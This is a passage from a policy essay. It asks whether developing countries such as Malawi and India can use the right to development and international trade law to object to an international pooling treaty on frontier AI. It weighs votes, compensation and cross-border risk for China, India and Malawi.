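Developing countries tried to outlaw this kind of pressure when states negotiated the Vienna Convention, which makes a treaty void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. Nineteen countries, nearly all from Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed an amendment to include economic and political pressure in the meaning of "force". They withdrew it after Western opposition and accepted a separate declaration, in which the conference condemned the use of economic pressure to make a state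 conclude a treaty. The United Nations (1969) circulated the declaration to its members, but the declaration did not add economic pressure to the Convention's grounds for voiding a treaty. In a 1970 consensus declaration, the United Nations recalled a duty not to use economic coercion against a state's political independence, and the 1974 Charter has a similar provision.

The leading judgment gives outsiders less protection than these declarations suggest. In the 1986 case *Military and Paramilitary Activities (Nicaragua/United States of America)*, Nicaragua complained that the United States had stopped giving it economic aid, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and then imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these measures might be lawful separately, but argued that together they amounted to unlawful intervention. The International Court of Justice did not accept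 this argument, but it found, by twelve votes to three, that the embargo broke the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

An excluded country would therefore probably do better relying on a trade treaty than on the right to development. Malawi belongs to the World Trade Organization, whose rules restrict export bans and discrimination between members. The pooling countries would reply that the rules include a security exception. In 2019 a WTO panel held, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could examine whether a government had met the conditions for using this exception. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself.

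Whether the pressure is fair depends partly on what the members withhold. If they refuse to sell Malawi the pooled body's own models, they deny it something the members made together. If they also stop a Kenyan company from selling Malawi ordinary medicines because an AI system helped design them, they interfere with trade between two other countries. The minister can then fairly say that pooling forbids Malawi to build, whatever the treaty's legal effect.

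### Did the right ever cover dangerous work?

Some supporters of pooling might accept that Malawi faces a ban but deny that they need to justify it. On their view, a right to development never included a right to do things that could kill people in other countries, just as a right to own a car never included a right to drive it on the pavement. Article 9 of the Declaration seems to support them, since under it no state, group or person has a right to any activity "aimed at the violation" of human rights.

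The words "aimed at" make this argument hard to apply to most AI laboratories. Engineers who hope to find a malaria drug are not aiming at anyone's rights, even if their model is dangerous. Article 30 of the Charter is more relevant because it makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. It covers only the environment, but the same reasoning can apply to other cross-border harms.

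Whether the right to development covers building frontier AI affects what other states owe a country that is kept from building it. If Malawi never had a right to build frontier AI, it has lost nothing. If it had one and other states overrode it for good reasons, they may still owe Malawi something, as a government owes a farmer for land it takes for a railway. The second view seems better, since the same training run might produce both a weapon and a cure. Western governments would find it awkward to disagree, because in disputes such as Texaco's they insisted that a state must pay for foreign property it takes, even when it has good reasons of its own for taking it.

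### Risk, limits and compensation

The best justification for a ban is that a country building frontier AI takes risks with other people's lives. Suppose an AI disaster would harm people everywhere equally. If a country has *p* people and the world has *P*, the share of the harm that falls on foreigners is

1 − *p* ÷ *P*.

In a world of 8.2 billion people, foreigners would suffer 99.7 per cent of the harm from a Malawian project and 82 per cent from an Indian one. Neither government can consent to the danger on behalf of everyone else. This is a strong reason to limit a people's freedom to develop, even if nobody doubts its competence or good intentions.

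But the same calculation gives 96 per cent for an American project. People in Malawi already face a risk from American and Chinese AI that they did not accept and have had almost no chance to influence. The argument from risk therefore supports restrictions on the countries now at the frontier at least as much as on anyone else. A ban that stopped India but left one country in control of the remaining project would need a further justification.

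People also disagree about how large the risk is. Finke assumes that governments willing to sign an agreement would consider it comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s, and notes that leading AI figures in both the United States and China have signed a statement to that effect. Their agreement is good evidence that the danger deserves attention, but it does not give a minister a probability to weigh against lost hospitals or jobs.

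Human rights lawyers would ask whether a milder measure could achieve the same aim. An equal limit on computing power for all countries would leave each of them free to do a great deal of research below it. But Finke points out that better data and methods would continue to make models more capable under such a limit. Supporters of pooling could argue that only a single project can slow down while this happens. They may be right, but nobody has tried strict common limits at the frontier, so they have not shown that the milder measure would fail.

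The length of the ban matters too. Finke looked at eight sets of arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. For AI, Finke recommends an initial fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when countries could safely resume development. A pooling treaty with such a procedure would be easier to defend than one that banned national projects indefinitely, because countries would know what had to happen before they could build again. But the procedure would do little for other countries if the leading countries alone decided when the conditions had been met.

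Finally, the minister argues that the benefits would not make up for the loss. For Malawi they probably would in material terms, since $19 per person in a good year and cheap access to the best models are worth more than a freedom it cannot use. India would receive less per person and give up prospects that are far more realistic than Malawi's. Money also does not fully replace a vote, since the founders could later reduce the payments.

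If the likely alternative is American control, as Forethought expects, a weak country has good reason to accept the offer, but this does not make the terms fair. The preamble to the Declaration sets a different standard of fairness, "equality of opportunity for development" for nations and individuals. By that standard, the founders would have to explain why the countries that had already used their freedom to develop AI should receive most of the votes once everyone else lost that freedom.

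### The same texts as an argument for a shared body

A different minister could start from the same right and reach almost the opposite conclusion. Peoples are entitled to take part in development, and states have a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. A few companies and countries now control frontier AI, which prevents most peoples from contributing to it or deciding anything important about it. An international body in which every country had an equal vote, and which really shared its knowledge, would remove much of this obstacle, so states should create one.

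There is considerable evidence of concentration. Effoduh and colleagues report that private investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, most of it in the United States and China. They cite a projection that developing countries other than China will receive about $1.7 trillion (11 per cent) of a $15.7 trillion gain from AI by 2030. The South Centre considers companies' self-regulation inadequate because nobody outside the companies can enforce it.

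The older texts address this situation more directly than they address pooling. Several of their provisions concern unequal power, but none concerns a common ban on a dangerous civilian technology. The Charter's opening principles rule out attempts to seek "hegemony and spheres of influence", and under Article 24 states should avoid harming the interests of developing countries through their economic dealings. The 1975 declaration calls for help in building scientific capacity and also sets out a duty to protect people from harmful uses of technology. An open, shared project could try to do both, which neither an American monopoly nor a race between companies is designed to do.

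Supporters of the right already use it to demand power in international bodies. The South Centre's *Input for the Special Rapporteur on the Right to Development* (2026) called development an inalienable human right and "not a charitable concession", and asked for a more democratic Security Council, World Bank and IMF. It did not propose a pooled AI project, but the same reasoning could apply to one. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that most states are not directly involved in international discussions of AI, and suggests that the strongest reason to include them may be a practical one, that rules work only if they apply worldwide. Otherwise, a developer that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another.

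However, the duty to cooperate does not specify a method. Governments could also reduce concentration through public computing centres, openly released models or stronger competition law, which would leave countries free to build their own systems. The right to development supports pooling only if the danger of many separate projects is serious enough to rule out these alternatives. A shared body would also have to produce something worth sharing, which the seabed Enterprise never did.

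Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for a coalition of democracies with weighted rather than equal votes, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up as much power as equal votes would require. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a project. The survey is a reason to worry about some members, but it asked about national government, not about how delegates should vote in an international body. Fear of dictatorship is also a reason to worry about giving one country most of the votes.

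Forethought's other objection is harder to answer. Giving each country one vote would give people very unequal voting weight. India has about 67 times as many people as Malawi, so each Malawian would have about 67 times the voting weight of each Indian. The Declaration makes the human person, not the state, the central subject of development. A better rule might require both a majority of countries and countries representing most of the world's people, as the European Union does in a modified form for many decisions.

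Equal votes could also leave the leading countries with very little control, because the Group of 77 could pass even decisions that required a two-thirds majority. The countries supplying most of the chips, money and engineers would probably not join unless the treaty let them block at least some decisions.

### Three arrangements and three countries

The strength of the objection and of the opposite argument depends on who would control the body and how close a country is to building frontier AI. China is at the frontier (Finke puts it about seven months behind the United States), India is nearer to it than most developing countries, and Malawi is far from it. The table compares how three options would affect each country: a project with an American majority, a universal body with equal votes, and no pooling.

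| Arrangement | Country | The objection to pooling | The argument for a shared body |
|---|---|---|---|
| American majority | China | Strong: it would stop existing work for a minority vote | Counts against the project, because one country controls most decisions |
| American majority | India | Strongest: it would give up realistic prospects for about 1% and no free seat | Counts against the project |
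| American majority | Malawi | Weak on building, stronger on chips and votes | Supports the payments but not the distribution of power |
| Equal votes | China | Moderate: a large loss, and one vote for 17% of the world's people | Supports the body, and would require China to share |
| Equal votes | India | Fairly weak, if it receives training and knowledge | Supports the body |
| Equal votes | Malawi | Very weak | Supports the body most strongly |
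| No pooling | China | Does not arise | Counts partly against China, as an owner of the technology |
| No pooling | India | Does not arise, though chip controls raise a similar complaint | Counts against the present concentration |
| No pooling | Malawi | Does not arise | Counts most strongly against the present concentration |

India has a stronger objection to an American-led project than Malawi does, though Malawi may attract more sympathy. India has companies and universities that might reach the frontier, and it would have to give up that chance before finding out whether they could. Malawi's complaint is mainly that other countries would make the decisions and could cut off its supplies, and the project's founders could address much of that by changing the terms.

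China would lose the most under either form of pooling, but the safety case for restricting China is also the strongest, because it can build dangerous systems now. That case applies equally to the United States. An American-led project could justify asking China to stop much more easily if American companies had stopped too and China had real power over what the project did next.

Without pooling, Malawi keeps its freedom to build frontier AI but may still lack the chips to do so. The present arrangement looks especially bad for Malawi on one of the tests that Effoduh and colleagues propose, which is who bears the burdens of AI. Its people share the danger of a global disaster but receive few of the profits. A universal body would be better for them even with a ban on national projects, provided it worked and shared more than finished products. If it did not work, they would have given up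 the chance to choose between competing suppliers and received very little in return.

### When the people might prefer the pooled body

Both ministers assume that they speak for their people. A Malawian farmer might be happy for an international body to build AI if that body gave her free medical advice in Chichewa and a yearly payment. Malawi's government might still object because it wanted to control the technology or receive the money itself. Could it object in the name of its people's right to development?

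The texts give governments only a conditional power to speak in this way. Under Article 1 of the Charter, a state chooses its economic and political system "in accordance with the will of its people". The Declaration ties a state's right to make development policy to the population's "active, free and meaningful participation", and encourages popular participation "in all spheres". A government that has never asked its citizens about AI, or that jails those who disagree, has a poor claim to exercise the right for them. Whether the people or the state holds the right therefore affects who may use it to reject an offer.

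Nobody knows what most of the people concerned would choose. Finke found that public support for limiting AI development appears plausible in the United States and Britain, but that data are sparse in most countries. Someone who favours limits may not favour pooling, and poll results could change considerably once people learned who would have the votes.

It is dangerous to let other countries decide when a government no longer represents its people. Colonial powers often claimed to know what the people they ruled wanted, and the founders of a pooled body would have an interest in dismissing any government that refused to join. A government's refusal should therefore normally count in diplomacy, even if its democratic record is poor. The refusal shows that the government does not consent, but it is much weaker evidence that the treaty would violate its people's rights.

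The same doubts apply when a government accepts. A dictator might sign a pooling treaty because the payments would go to his treasury, and his people might lose a freedom they would have preferred to keep. A referendum or a free parliamentary vote would make either decision more credible. The treaty could also send some benefits directly to individuals, so that people did not depend entirely on their government's honesty.

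### What descent from an earlier demand can prove

Today's claims to AI resemble those of 1974, and some texts also link them historically. The 1975 declaration cites the Charter, the 1986 Declaration mentions a new international economic order, and the Global Digital Compact of 2024 cites the right to development. A lawyer can use these links to interpret an unclear phrase. If an AI treaty included "the right to development", for example, the phrase's history would be a reason to read it as covering conditions between countries as well as within them.

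A claim to AI does not become law just by descending from older demands for technology. Over fifty years of such demands, the owners of technology have mostly refused to accept a duty to provide it, which may even be evidence that customary international law contains no such duty.

A demand's age does not make it fair, either. If a monopoly over AI would hurt Malawi's farmers, that would be a reason to object even if the New International Economic Order had never been proposed. Likewise, a critic cannot refute a claim to AI by pointing out that Idi Amin's Uganda voted for something similar.

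In 1974, developing countries wanted companies to share technology that the companies already owned and sold. A government resisting pooling might use the same language, but it would be asking for permission to build something that other states considered too dangerous for any country to build alone. The 1974 demand supports a claim to the pooled body's knowledge better than it supports a right to work outside that body. Developing countries also supported a ban on independent mining of the international seabed, so they have not consistently defended national freedom.

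Developing countries have a stronger argument about trust, based on past agreements. Several agreements they accepted promised help with technology that proved hard to obtain, and the 1994 seabed agreement removed the duty to sell technology before anyone had invoked that duty. These cases do not establish a right to AI, but they are good evidence that loosely worded promises may not be kept. A government could reasonably cite them when asking for voting rights, training and access to chips before it closes its own laboratories.
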